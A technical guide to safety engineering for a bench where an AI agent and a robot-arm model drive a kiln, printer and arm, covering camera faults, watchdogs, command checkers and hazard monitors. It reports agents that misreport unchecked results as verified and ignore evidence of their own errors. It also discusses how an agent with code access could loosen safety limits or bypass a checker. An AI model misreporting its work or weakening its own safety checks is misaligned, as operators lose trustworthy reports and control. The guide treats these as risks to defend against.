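| GR00T, scene frozen | 7.3% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T, wrist black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
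| GR00T, wrist frozen | 0.0% | 28.0% | 82.0% |

Success rates don't show most of the danger. When π0.5's wrist camera was black or frozen, the robot usually failed at its task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would rate both faults as severe. But the frozen camera led to sustained high force in 36.0% of attempts, and the black one in none. The robot also pushed an uninvolved object out of place in 42.7% of attempts with the frozen camera, compared with 5.3% with the black one.

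A force above the 100-newton threshold does not necessarily mean an injury, because the threshold is below the 140-newton clamping limit for a hand and the measurement includes the arm pressing against itself. But an arm that pushes this hard against furniture could push as hard against a hand.

A frozen image is more dangerous because it looks normal. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, the models commanded movements in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the directions were unrelated, plausibly because the image keeps showing the gripper short of its target and the model keeps pushing it forward. A detector that reacts within the first second could therefore stop the arm before its movements go badly wrong.

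The timing of the fault also matters. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still completed 69.3% of its tasks, and high force occurred in only 2.0% of attempts. When the camera went black at this stage, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 2.0% when it froze, a difference small enough to be chance. In versions of the models trained without the arm's position readings, a black camera led to many more drops than a frozen one, at 28.7% against 6.7% for π0.5 and 42.7% against 6.7% for GR00T. The π0.5 model that its developers released for these tasks does not use position readings, so a builder should check whether a model uses them before choosing it.

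A second camera also doesn't provide the backup that a second thermocouple does. When Suh and colleagues erased only the objects from the wrist camera's image, the success rate fell to 2.7% or less, even though the scene camera still showed the objects.

The researchers repeated the camera faults on a real WidowX, a small robot arm, using π0.5 to control it as it put a block into a bowl. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the scene camera's image was black and five when it was frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. The simulated arm had moved closer to its joint limits when a camera froze, but the real arm did not clearly do so. This may be partly because its controller limited the size of each step and kept the joints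 one degree inside their limits. Ten trials per condition are too few to show small differences, and the researchers did not report contact forces for the real arm.

### Two ways of coping with a faulty camera

Suh and colleagues first retrained π0.5 with one camera black in a fifth of the training examples. Training with a black scene camera raised success from 22.0% to 94.0% when that camera was black. When the scene camera was frozen, the same training raised success from 2.7% to 53.0% and reduced the share of attempts that disturbed other objects from 25.3% to 6.0%. Training with a black wrist camera raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% when that camera was black, and from zero to 30.0% when it was frozen.

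Retraining the arm for a scene-camera fault had mixed effects when the wrist camera froze instead. In the version without position readings, the share of steps in which a joint moved too fast fell from 2.93% to 0.39%, but the share with unwanted contact rose from 5.91% to 9.98%. The robot still never completed the task.

The other method needs no retraining. A detector flags any image that is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one, and the program replaces the model's internal representation of that image with an average taken from normal images. With a frozen scene camera, π0.5's successes rose from 9 to 102 out of 150, and the arm disturbed fewer objects. With a black scene camera, successes rose from 34 to 97, but the share of attempts that disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. When the wrist camera went black after the arm had grasped the object, the replacement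 reduced successes from 115 to 76. It also reduced GR00T's success with a black scene camera.

The researchers suggest that a black image makes the arm move less, while the model may treat the average image as a valid view and act on it. The detector is the most useful part of this method for the example bench. Once a program detects that a camera has failed, it should stop the arm, because a late print does much less harm than an arm pushing blindly into the kiln.

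### Detecting stale data

The simplest check for a frozen camera image uses a timestamp and a frame counter, a number that goes up by one with each image. The camera has to add both, because if the receiving program adds the time, a frozen image gets a fresh timestamp whenever the program reads it. The program should reject an image that is too old or whose counter has not advanced. Some faulty cameras keep counting while they repeat the same image, so the program should also compare each image's pixels with those of the previous one. Two real images are almost never identical because of electronic noise.

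The next check compares commanded motion with measured motion. If the controller commands a movement and the joint does not follow, something is blocking the arm or the drive has failed. If the joints move but the wrist camera's image doesn't change, the image is stale. The image check only works while the arm is moving, since the image can also stay the same when a working arm is still.

In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for the model π0. The monitor compares camera images with the robot's joint positions and recent commands. In 2,000 simulated attempts with frozen images, it brought the robot to a final stop every time, allowing two more small movements after detecting the fault. Without the monitor's stopping function, the robot made an average of 259 more movements after detection. Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that the stop avoids a collision.

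A simpler monitor tested in the same study checked only the age of the images and whether they repeated. It held the arm still for almost all of each frozen-image attempt but never ended the job, so the arm could have started moving again as soon as new images arrived. It was also too strict. When images were only three frames late, the unprotected VLA still completed 76.2% of its tasks, but with the simple monitor the arm kept waiting and completed none. A builder should therefore measure the normal delay before setting the limit, and should turn a long hold into a latched fault.

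A third check compares two sensors that should agree. If the scene camera shows the gripper at the printer while the joint sensors place it at the kiln, one of them is wrong, and the program can stop the arm without first working out which. It can compare the kiln's two thermocouples in the same way.

None of these checks works if a program fills gaps in the data with invented numbers. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a machine for mixing liquids and measuring the angle at which a drop meets a surface. The target was 65 degrees, but the agent's script recorded every failed measurement as 180. Two measurements failed because a light had shifted slightly, and both were of mixtures close to the best found so far. The optimisation program therefore treated these mixtures as very poor, and the agent recognised the mistake only when it reviewed the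 results. Similarly, a program that recorded a missing kiln temperature as 0 °C would turn the heater to full power. Programs should record missing readings as missing and treat them as faults.

### Choosing the watchdog time

The watchdog should run in the arm's controller or a separate safety controller, because a watchdog inside the VLA's own program can freeze along with it. If any command resets the watchdog's timer, a VLA with a frozen camera never trips it, since the commands keep arriving on time. Each command should therefore carry the timestamp of the image it was based on, and the watchdog should measure the age of that image. This requires the camera and the controller to have synchronised clocks.

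The age limit depends on how far the arm can safely travel without a new image. Suppose the gripper is 0.50 m from the kiln when the last good image arrives. The controller takes 0.05 seconds to start braking. The arm brakes at the same rate as before, which stops it from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds (3.33 m/s²), and the builder wants 0.05 m to spare. For a speed *v* and a watchdog time *T*:

*v* × (*T* + 0.05) + *v*² / (2 × 3.33) + 0.05 ≤ 0.50

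| Arm speed | Longest watchdog time |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.25 s |
| 0.69 m/s | 0.50 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.77 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.71 s |

At full speed, the watchdog would stop an arm that is working normally. In the camera-fault simulations, π0.5 carried out five movements between plans, at 20 per second, which took 0.25 seconds. If planning takes another 0.1 seconds, the image is 0.35 seconds old by the end of the last movement, even without a fault. A watchdog limit of 0.50 seconds allows for a slightly late plan but requires the arm to stay below 0.69 m/s. The VLA on the WidowX planned only once every eight movements, at nine per second. A model that plans this rarely would need a limit of about one second, which restricts the bench arm to about 0.4 m/s.

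The controller has to enforce the speed limit, because the calculation fails if the VLA can exceed it. The 0.50 m is the distance to a fixed object, not to a person. The light curtain stops the arm independently of the VLA, so a longer watchdog time doesn't increase the separation distance from people.

A watchdog on the agent's messages to the kiln can have a much longer timeout, because a kiln that went to full power during a 1,000 °C hold would gain only about 15 K in five minutes.

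### Warnings that lead to nothing

Detecting a fault does not help if the agent is only sent a message and carries on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of language-model agents. In 68 of them (72%), evidence that the agent was mistaken was available before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One agent assigned to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified.

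Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by planning again or repeating a step, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief. The study examined failed runs, so these numbers do not show how often agents catch a mistake in time.

Agents that control simulated robots have a similar weakness. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) found that models often ignored hazards during a household task, even though they had correctly identified the same hazards when asked. In many cases, the model left the hazard out when it described the scene during the task.

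An agent may also be unable to react until its current action ends. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes an outdoor robot whose battery can fall below its warning level just after it sets off. The robot may keep driving away from its shelter until it finishes that drive, because the agent makes corrections only between actions. A half-hour hold in the kiln could also be a single action, in which case the agent could not react to a fault until the hold ended.

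The stale-image check and the watchdog should therefore trigger the stop themselves, then notify the agent. The agent can have its own way to request a stop, but it should not be able to cancel one.

### Stopping without dropping the load

Stopping the arm halfway through a task can cause harm if the gripper lets go. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues let a vision-language-action model begin a simulated task, then handed control to a version trained to refuse that task. One such version, which had learned to return the arm to its starting position, almost never completed a forbidden task when it had control from the start. But when the forbidden task was to turn on a stove, it did so in 97.5% of attempts after an early handover and in every attempt after a later one. When the forbidden task was to put a wine bottle on a rack, it never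 completed the task, but it dropped the bottle in 65% of attempts after a late handover.

The researchers' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), takes recordings of the forbidden task and replaces each movement with a command to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The VLA trains on these examples along with normal recordings of the permitted tasks. The examples have to come from the whole task, because a version trained only on the moments before the gripper closed refused to start the task but nearly always finished it after a handover.

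With SAFI, the share of attempts that completed the forbidden task after a handover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%. The researchers recorded no drops or other physical incidents. The success rate on permitted tasks was 93.1% to 96.9%, compared with 94.2% to 99.2% for the original model.

A scripted hold is a better choice than SAFI when the controller has already determined that the arm must stop. The scripted hold needs no training, and the held object moved only 1.3 cm on average, compared with 3.1 cm under SAFI. SAFI is useful when the model itself has to detect a forbidden task and stop. It was not trained to respond to a frozen camera.

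The evidence is also limited to one VLA in simulation, with a single training run for each task. The researchers included only tasks in which a scripted hold had already worked. Even among these, SAFI completed one bowl-moving task in 27.5% of attempts after a late handover. When the researchers doubled the length of the test, the share of attempts that ended with the gripper still touching that bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

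Holding still is not always safe. Liu and colleagues point out that an unstable object, or contact already under way, may need a controlled movement instead. If the bench arm stops with a hot ceramic part above the printer, the controller could move the part to a fireproof tray along a fixed path, but only if the joint sensors still work and the path is clear.

### Restarting too soon

People approach a stopped arm to find out what went wrong. If it restarts by itself, it may hit someone leaning over it, and unexpected activation is the most common type of accident in the robot accident reports. A stop caused by a fault should therefore be latched.

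A machine can start an old job even without an AI agent. On 15 August 2023, Bambu Lab printers around the world began printing without anyone starting a job. According to Fabbaloo's *Unintended Printathon* (2023), they seemed to be repeating their last jobs. If the earlier print was still on the bed, the printer tried to print on top of it, and the moving toolhead sometimes hit it. TechRadar's *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* (2023) reports that some printers were damaged.

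Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023) first explained that the company's cloud service had resent some jobs after receiving no confirmation of them. Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) gives a more specific cause. A connection had failed, but the software reported that it was working again while messages to start printing accumulated. When the connection was actually restored, the service sent them all, and idle printers began to print.

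Bambu Lab responded by having its servers discard outdated print jobs, and planned to add a similar check to the printers. It also announced that printers with a laser sensor would check the bed for an old print, and that other models would ask the owner to confirm that the bed was clear. Rejecting old commands is the right remedy, because a delayed command is out of date, like a frozen image. The confirmation is weaker because owners can turn it off, and because it also appears in the company's phone app, where someone could probably confirm that the bed is clear without looking at it. On the bench, each start command should expire within a minute or so, and a fault should delete every command still waiting.

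A reset should allow the machine to start again, but starting it should take a separate command, so that the arm doesn't move as soon as someone presses the reset button. The machine's fault state also has to persist through a power cut. Otherwise, an agent that can reboot the bench computer can clear the fault without anyone looking at the machine.

The chemistry robot that Möller and colleagues connected to their agent has a good version of this rule. The program between the agent and the robot may restart the robot's work after an unexpected fault, such as a sensor that stops responding, but not after a fault that would happen again, such as an impossible recipe. The program identifies each fault by its type and the device it came from, and ignores details that vary, such as times and volumes. If the same fault happens twice in a row, the robot stays stopped until a person intervenes.

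The program saves the fault count to disk, so restarting the server does not clear it. If the server restarts during a job, it puts the robot into an error state and marks the unfinished experiments as failed. Before the robot can run again, a technician has to log in at the computer beside it and confirm which vials are in the machine. The agent can't do this remotely.

In the same laboratory, one experiment failed because the measuring instrument rejected a setting. The monitoring program automatically submitted another run with the same setting before the agent could replace the program, and the agent had to stop the whole series. Later, an experiment failed its quality check twice, and the agent advised against repeating it automatically. The human operator decided to try once more, which was a reasonable risk for a chemical measurement, and that attempt passed.

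The bench needs stricter rules for some faults. It could allow one automatic retry after a lost network message, but an overheated kiln or an arm that has touched someone should stay stopped after the first fault. The chemistry robot's count also returns to zero after a successful run, so if a kiln relay sticks once in every five firings, the count never reaches two. The bench should therefore also keep a total for each type of fault, without resetting it after successful runs, and lock out the kiln the first time a relay sticks.

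## Checking commands before they reach the machine

A few lines of ordinary code can stop an agent's request for 1,832 °C before it reaches the kiln. This code, called a command checker, runs between the model and the hardware and compares each command with fixed rules. It belongs in the translating program for the kiln and the printer, and in the controller or just ahead of it for the arm. The checker always gives the same answer for the same command and machine state, so a person can read its rules and test them.

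A checker can fail by letting a dangerous command through or by refusing a legitimate one. Wrong refusals also affect safety because, like false alarms, they tempt people to weaken the checker.

### Seven checks, in order

Suppose the agent tells the kiln to heat to 1,000 °C at 150 °C an hour, hold for 30 minutes and switch off. Meanwhile, the VLA commands the gripper to move to the printer's bed at 0.5 m/s to fetch a print. Both commands pass every check if the kiln door is shut, the printer is idle and a person has approved the job. The table shows a change to each command that would make it fail.

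| Check | The heating command fails if it | The arm movement fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed action | Also asks to turn off the kiln's error codes | Also asks to raise the force limit |
| Value within range | Asks for 1,832 °C | Ends inside the printer's frame |
| Rate of change | Gives no heating rate | Jumps 10 cm from one target to the next |
| Duration | Has no end | Runs for a full second on one image |
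| Machine state | Arrives while the door is open | Arrives while the printer is printing |
| Permission | Differs from the approved schedule | Enters the kiln on a job approved only for the printer |
| Simulation | Asks for a rate the kiln can't reach | Swings the elbow into the kiln |

The checker should accept only actions on a permitted list, because a list of forbidden actions leaves out whatever its author did not think of. A command to stop the arm or switch off a heater should always pass, even if every other check fails.

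**Value within range.** Besides checking the unit, the code has to handle a value that is not a number, which a failed calculation can produce. In most programming languages, a comparison with such a value is false, so the rule "refuse if the temperature is above 1,220" lets it through. The rule "accept only if the temperature is between 0 and 1,220" rejects it, because a value passes only when the comparison is true.

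**Rate of change.** If the kiln receives only a setpoint of 1,000 °C, it heats at full power. In the model kiln, that means 8 K a minute at first, which could crack the samples. For the arm, the rate depends on the distance between successive targets. At 50 targets a second and a limit of 1.0 m/s, they can be at most 2 cm apart. A jump of 10 cm, which can easily occur where one chunk ends and the next begins, would need 5 m/s.

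The example firing takes about seven hours, so an eight-hour limit on duration lets it through but stops a schedule left open-ended.

A checker needs live readings from the machine, because the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of "Switch the heater on", which its rules for a mixing tank allow at 40 °C and forbid at 92 °C. A checker that receives only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman tested four small open models on 15 such pairs. Without the readings, no model reliably distinguished the two cases in a pair, even when it had the rules. With the readings, the models got between 0 and 13 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but the same rules had defined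 the correct answers.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can defer a command to a person instead of accepting or rejecting it. Deferring is the right response when a reading is missing, for example from a door switch.

**Permission.** Approval has to reach the checker through a channel that the agent can't write to. The words "the supervisor has approved this" in a command aren't proof of approval, because anyone or anything, including the agent, could have written them. A person can't approve 50 arm targets a second, so permission for the arm covers a whole job and the space it needs.

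**Simulation.** The last check predicts what the command would do. Suppose the samples tolerate 200 °C an hour and the agent commands that rate. The command passes the rate check, but the heat equation shows that the model kiln can't keep up above about 950 °C. It would run at full power and lag behind its schedule, just as it would with a slipped thermocouple. For the arm, a simulation can show that the elbow would hit the kiln even though the gripper's path is clear. The arm simulation can only cover the current chunk, because the VLA's later movements depend on images that haven't been taken yet.

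This order puts the fast checks first. The first four need little more than the command itself, while a person's approval can take hours and a detailed simulation can take minutes. Someone may open the kiln door during the wait, so the checker has to repeat the machine-state check just before it sends the command. For a large job, the simulation can run before the approval, so that the approver sees the predicted result.

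### Refusing or correcting

When a command fails a check, the checker can refuse it or change it into one that passes. Refusal is better for the kiln, because cutting 1,832 °C to the permitted 1,220 °C would still overheat the samples by 220 degrees, and the agent might not notice. For the arm, slowing a movement that is too fast is usually harmless, while refusing it partway through still requires a controlled stop.

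When the checker refuses a command, the earlier command stays in force, which can leave the machine unsafe. If the agent sends a kiln's firing schedule one step at a time and the checker refuses the step that lowers the temperature, the kiln stays at 1,000 °C. The checker should therefore examine the whole schedule before any of it starts.

### How three laboratories do it

Three working systems from 2026 place their checks in different parts of the control chain, and their agents have very different access to heat.

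JARVIS, run by Claude Opus 5.5, builds circuit boards with a robot arm, a printer for conductive ink and a machine that places components. Its agent heats the printer's bed to 240 °C to cure the ink and melt the solder. Zhou and colleagues set limits in code on the arm's speed, the bed's temperature and the heating time. A program may move or heat a machine only with explicit permission. The heating program switches the heater off if the bed gets too hot or takes too long to warm, or if the temperature reading stops.

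These rules resemble the ones in printer firmware, but JARVIS's control programs run on a computer that reaches the printer through a USB cable. If the cable comes out, the reading stops and the "off" command can't get through, so only the printer's own protections remain.

JARVIS's exclusion zones change with the state of the machines. The arm may enter the space of the printer's moving carriage only while the printer reports that the carriage is at its tool-change position. Before the arm reaches into the placement machine, that machine must report that no job is running, its head is parked, and its nozzles are empty and raised. Every new movement runs first at reduced speed, and a person stands by the arm's emergency stop during every run.

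In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8 write the control scripts for a trapped-ion system, which holds charged atoms in electric fields and controls them with lasers. A filter scans each script for forbidden kinds of code, then runs it in a simulation on a separate computer. The simulation lists every operation the script would carry out, and the filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits for that device.

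A script that passes receives a single-use token that is valid only for its exact contents. If the filter can't determine whether a script passes, for example because no limits are on file for a device or the simulation is down, it blocks the script and refers it to a person. A person also has to approve operations that could do irreversible damage.

The filter keeps a record of scripts it has passed and approves identical copies without simulating them again. If the operator tightens a limit, the old approvals stay valid until the operator deletes them. On the bench, a stored approval for a 1,200 °C firing could likewise remain valid after the operator lowers the limit to 1,100 °C, so changing a limit should automatically cancel every stored approval.

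In the trapped-ion experiment, the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms. That is the safest arrangement for a heater, but it would not work on the example bench, where the agent's job is to fire the kiln.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write recipes for a sputtering system, which coats a surface with atoms knocked off a piece of material in a vacuum chamber. The agent used Claude Opus 5 at first and later Claude Fable 5.1. Its access key let it read the machine's state and run recipes, but not command a device directly. The machine's control application checks every call against the key and applies the same interlocks to the agent as to a person using the operator panel.

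Because the software shares the panel's interlocks, there is no second set of rules that could become inconsistent with the first. But operators follow written instructions, not interlocks, to limit how fast the power rises and how long a run lasts, so the software does not enforce either limit. A kiln with this arrangement would accept a hold of several days if its panel did.

### What each system tested

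JARVIS completed its 42-step build in 2 hours and 39 minutes without human help. Zhou and colleagues do not report deliberately causing a fault, such as by unplugging the bed's sensor, or how many commands were refused. The run shows that the limits allow a normal build, but it gives little evidence that the heater's switch-off rules would work during a fault.

The rehearsal is more informative. The agent scanned the bench and built a digital twin, a simulation that also runs the bench's real control programs. It rehearsed the build there and found five defects before using any material. Four concerned the board's quality or the test at the end. The fifth concerned the exclusion zone around the printer, which had to open for each of eight tool changes and stay closed otherwise. If the zone had never opened, the checker would have refused legitimate tool changes.

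The agent also graded every step of the rehearsal by the strength of its evidence, from "proven" on the real bench to "assumed". The build could start only when no movement depended on an assumed value. This is a good rule for the example bench too, where a guessed shelf height could put the gripper through a kiln wall.

The trapped-ion system has the best data on wrong refusals. Its filter approved all 631 scripts in a set of realistic calibration routines. The true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 0.5%, even if the set resembles what the agent will write in future.

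The count also leaves out scripts that act on what they measure, which the filter is designed to reject when it recognises them, although many would be harmless. The simulated light detector always reports zero, so the simulation follows only one branch of such a script. These scripts are needed more on the bench, where ordinary temperature control raises the kiln's power when the reading is low and cuts it when the reading is high. A simulation with a fixed reading would check only one of those two responses.

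Penkov and colleagues found that the program that checks recipes wrongly refused some of them because it treated some punctuation inside comments as commands. Those recipes passed only after the comments were removed. The program also did not check the names of settings, so a recipe with a wrong name passed and then failed on the machine. They give no rate for either error, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the safety layer. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the paper lists 16 defects, many in that software.

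| | JARVIS | Trapped-ion system | Sputtering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the checks run | Bench's control computer | Filter ahead of the control software | Control application |
| Agent's access to heat or power | Bed up to 240 °C | None to the oven | Power supplies, through recipes |
| Simulation | Whole build | Each new script | Emulator, used before the real runs |
| Person's part | Approves the plan, stands by the emergency stop | Approves sensitive operations | Loads the samples, applies the remaining rules |
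| Legitimate commands wrongly refused | No count | 0 of 631 scripts | No count, one known cause |

Rules that a model has translated from written text do worse. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn laboratory rules such as "do not mix with sodium hypochlorite" into checks that a program can run. In simulation, with rules from sources the model had not trained on, the rate of wrong interventions was 6.2% and the rate of unsafe events was 23.8%, compared with 11.3% and 39.5% for the model without this training. The best version reproduced the exact condition of a rule only 23.1% of the time. A model can save a builder typing, but a person has to compare every condition with the original rule.

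### Safe-SDL's proposal

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a complete safety design for self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. The first of its three main parts is a written definition of the conditions under which the laboratory may run by itself, such as maximum temperatures and pressures.

The second part is a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may let *h* shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

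d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

For the kiln, *h* could be 1,240 − *T*, which puts the software's limit 10 K below the independent one. With the heat equation, the rule becomes a cap on the heater's power:

*P* ≤ *G*(*T* − *T*a) + *Cγ*(1,240 − *T*)

If *γ* is 1/600 per second, the cap at 1,220 °C is 8 kW, so the elements can still run at full power. At 1,230 °C it is 7.05 kW, and at 1,240 °C it is 6.1 kW, just enough to hold that temperature. When the agent asks for more than the cap, the controller supplies only the cap. The kiln heats more slowly as it nears the limit, so it does not overshoot and trip a cutoff.

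The third part makes each operation all-or-nothing, like a bank transfer. The system logs the request, locks the machines involved so that no other program can use them, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries the operation out, and confirms that the machine reached the intended state. On the bench, the lock would stop the agent from starting a print while the arm is still reaching for the previous one.

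These ideas are sensible, and control barrier functions are well established in robotics, but the combined design has hardly been tested. *Safe-SDL* supports it with descriptions of other groups' systems and with other groups' benchmarks, in which language models often missed laboratory hazards. The benchmark results are a good reason to have a checker, but they do not measure how well this one works.

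*Safe-SDL*'s strongest claim is that its design prevented a thermal runaway in a chemical reactor. In the paper's account, an AI planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once, the simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, and the system rejected the command until the planner spread the addition over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented case but shows only an illustrated timeline, with no reactor measurements. Its closing note defers results from real deployments to future versions.

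The paper links the case to an existing laboratory system called UniLabOS. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes simulation before execution, locks on shared equipment and a check that a device is free. It reports four case studies, none of which involves a prevented thermal runaway. In the closest one, a water-splitting experiment, impurities in the water rose sharply and the system automatically changed how it powered the cell. The current fell from 1.5 to about 0.69 amps, which protected the catalyst. Both papers use the abbreviation CRUTD, but in *UniLabOS* it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, a way of keeping records of materials matched to the physical materials. Installing UniLabOS does not give a laboratory Safe-SDL's sequence of safety tests.

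### Commands that pass and still do harm

A checker can only compare a command with the facts it receives. The 1,000 °C schedule passes every check even if someone has left a plastic part in the kiln. In the sputtering system, a complete run on an empty holder once passed every check because the machine had no sensor for a missing sample. Another recipe passed with no warnings and produced layers whose repeating thickness was 20% too large. Only measurements after the run revealed either mistake. Obi and colleagues point out that rule-based checks catch only what an engineer thought to check for. The checker's rules should therefore come from the machine's hazard list.

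The facts the checker relies on can also be wrong. If the kiln's thermocouple has slipped out and reads 60 °C, the machine-state check passes and the simulation starts from the wrong temperature. The control barrier function doesn't limit the heater either, because at 60 °C it caps power at 118 kW, far more than the elements can supply. The checker therefore needs to compare the reading with that of the kiln's second thermocouple.

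Wrong labels can mislead a checker in the same way. Before the sputtering runs, Penkov found that the machine's configuration had the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. The emulator used the same configuration, so recipes that named the right gas ran correctly there but would have opened the wrong valve on the real machine. Simulation could not have revealed the swap, so someone has to open each valve, or switch on each heater, on the real machine and see which one responds.

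A checker can't open a welded relay either, so the kiln still needs its independent limit. Even when the hardware works, stopping may take time. Aborting the sputtering system took about 30 seconds, and an open message window on the operator's screen could delay the shutdown until someone closed it.

If the connection drops just after the agent sends a command, the agent can't tell whether the machine received it. The sputtering system's link resends only requests for information, because resending a command could open a valve and then close it again. After a lost connection, the bench's program should likewise read the kiln's setpoint before sending anything else.

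The checker protects nothing if the agent can bypass it. Wang and colleagues gave their agent a connection that leads only to the filter and can't be used to open a terminal. Penkov and colleagues gave theirs no access to files, a terminal or the web. If an agent also writes and runs programs on the bench computer, the checker needs to be on a different computer that has the only connection to the machines.

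### When the agent writes the safety code

JARVIS's agent wrote the code that runs its bench, including the device drivers, the programs that operate each machine and the digital twin. It also corrected the faulty exclusion zone that the rehearsal exposed. The printer's application will not print on a board that is not flat enough, and printed traces make a board less flat, so during every build the agent loosens the flatness limit before the solder paste goes on and restores it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues state that no person sets these values.

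That adjustment is reasonable and concerns print quality. But the same kind of access would let an agent loosen a temperature limit to get past an alarm.

The same misunderstanding can end up in the code, its tests and the simulation, which is a common-cause failure in software. Suppose the kiln reports its temperature in Celsius, but the agent treats the readings as Fahrenheit. It writes a check that switches the heater off at 2,282, the Fahrenheit equivalent of 1,250 °C. Its test supplies a reading of 2,300 and confirms that the heater goes off, and its simulated kiln also reports in Fahrenheit. Every test passes, but the real kiln's readings never get high enough to trip the check. JARVIS's rule that every value must carry its source would help only if a person compares the sources with the manual.

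*Safe-SDL* suggests keeping the safety-critical code small and proving mathematically that it meets its specification. This is worth doing for a checker of a few hundred lines. It would catch many programming errors, but not the Fahrenheit mistake if the specification contained it too.

An agent can still write most of the checker, and may well make fewer slips than a tired engineer. The review has to supply what the agent can't provide for itself:

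- A person takes the limits from the manuals and the hazard list and stores them in a file that the agent can read but not change.
- Someone other than the agent writes the tests, working from the hazard list and not from the code. They include values just inside and just outside each limit, a missing reading, an old reading and a wrong unit.
- The reviewer deletes one check at a time and confirms that a test then fails. If none does, nothing was testing that check.
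- The checker runs under an account that the agent can't use, and it refuses to start if its code differs from the version the person approved.

The sputtering experiment applied a similar separation to its results. The agent could write only to its own project in the laboratory notebook, and people entered the measurements used to decide whether its mirrors had passed. On the bench, the agent could be allowed to propose a new limit or a correction to the checker at any time. A tighter limit could take effect at once, while a looser one would wait until a person had read the reason for it and repeated the tests.

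## Cameras and language models as hazard monitors

A camera facing the kiln's open door could show a plastic part that a command checker would miss, and a vision model could recognise it as plastic. Such a learned monitor watches the room or reads the agent's plans, and warns people or stops a machine when it finds a hazard.

### What fixed sensors leave out

A fixed sensor measures one quantity and compares it with a limit. A ceiling heat alarm trips only after hot air reaches it, while a camera could show a wisp of smoke above the printer sooner. A floor scanner can detect that someone is beside the arm, but not that they have collapsed, and its beam passes over a puddle. A knife may weigh about as much as a spoon, so the arm's torque sensors can't distinguish between them when the gripper is holding one.

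Cameras can also show where a hazard is. Ordinary fire detectors give neither the position nor the size of a fire in its early stage. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without this information, a mobile robot driving to a fixed parking spot could enter the flames.

### Detecting people, spills and open vials

Chemist Eye is a monitoring system for a chemistry laboratory in Liverpool where three mobile robots work. Its camera stations locate people, and a vision-language model (a model that answers written questions about images) then assesses each person. If someone isn't wearing a lab coat, the system freezes the robots and plays a spoken warning. If the person goes ten minutes without a coat, it messages the staff.

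Chemist Eye's reported 97% accuracy at spotting hazards comes from two tests on recorded images. In the first, the better model correctly classified 97.5% of 2,000 images by whether the person wore a lab coat. In the second, a person knelt or crawled to imitate an accident, and the same model distinguished these postures from standing or walking with 97% accuracy. Neither test involved fires, which Chemist Eye detects with a fixed rule that triggers when an infrared camera measures more than 55 °C at a chosen spot.

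Accuracy depended heavily on how the questions were worded. A single yes-or-no question about the lab coat was 74% accurate, while asking three questions in a row and searching the answers for keywords raised accuracy to 97.5%. The posture test can't distinguish an injured technician from one who is kneeling to pick up a screw. Each posture check took 6.7 seconds, which is fast enough to call for help but far too slow to stop a robot arm.

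*PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the monitor on the robot itself, a wheeled base with an arm that carries sample vials. While the robot drives, a small image model checks the 70 cm of floor ahead for anything unusual, and a gas sensor measures solvent vapour. If either detects a problem, the robot stops and a second image model classifies the hazard. If that model labels the object harmless, the robot continues. Otherwise, the robot sends a photograph to a chemist and waits for permission. Before the arm picks up or puts down a rack, a similar check covers the area it will reach into.

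The full system raised no false alarms and missed no hazards in 60 runs, half of which had a planted hazard such as a spill or broken glass. Without the system, the robot failed in every run with a hazard. But 30 hazards are too few to establish that the miss rate is low, since it could still be almost 10%.

Each part of the system made mistakes when tested separately. The first image model was 92 to 97% accurate, and the gas sensor 88 to 90%. The second image model was 40 to 63% accurate before the researchers trained it on photographs of these tasks, and 90 to 98% afterwards. They collected 5,003 images for the two models and say that other tasks would need more training. A builder will probably need to photograph the bench many times, with and without hazards, before a monitor like this works there.

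The checks also take time. They lengthened a drive by 8% and the placing of a rack by 57%.

### What the error rates mean in use

An accuracy of 97% counts missed hazards and false alarms together, but a builder needs to know each rate. Suppose a monitor on the example bench checks the scene once a minute, raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when the scene is safe, and misses 3% of real hazards.

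A day has 1,440 minutes, so the monitor would stop the bench about 14 times a day for no reason. If a real hazard occurs once a week, that is about 100 false stops for every real one, and people will soon assume that the next alarm is false too.

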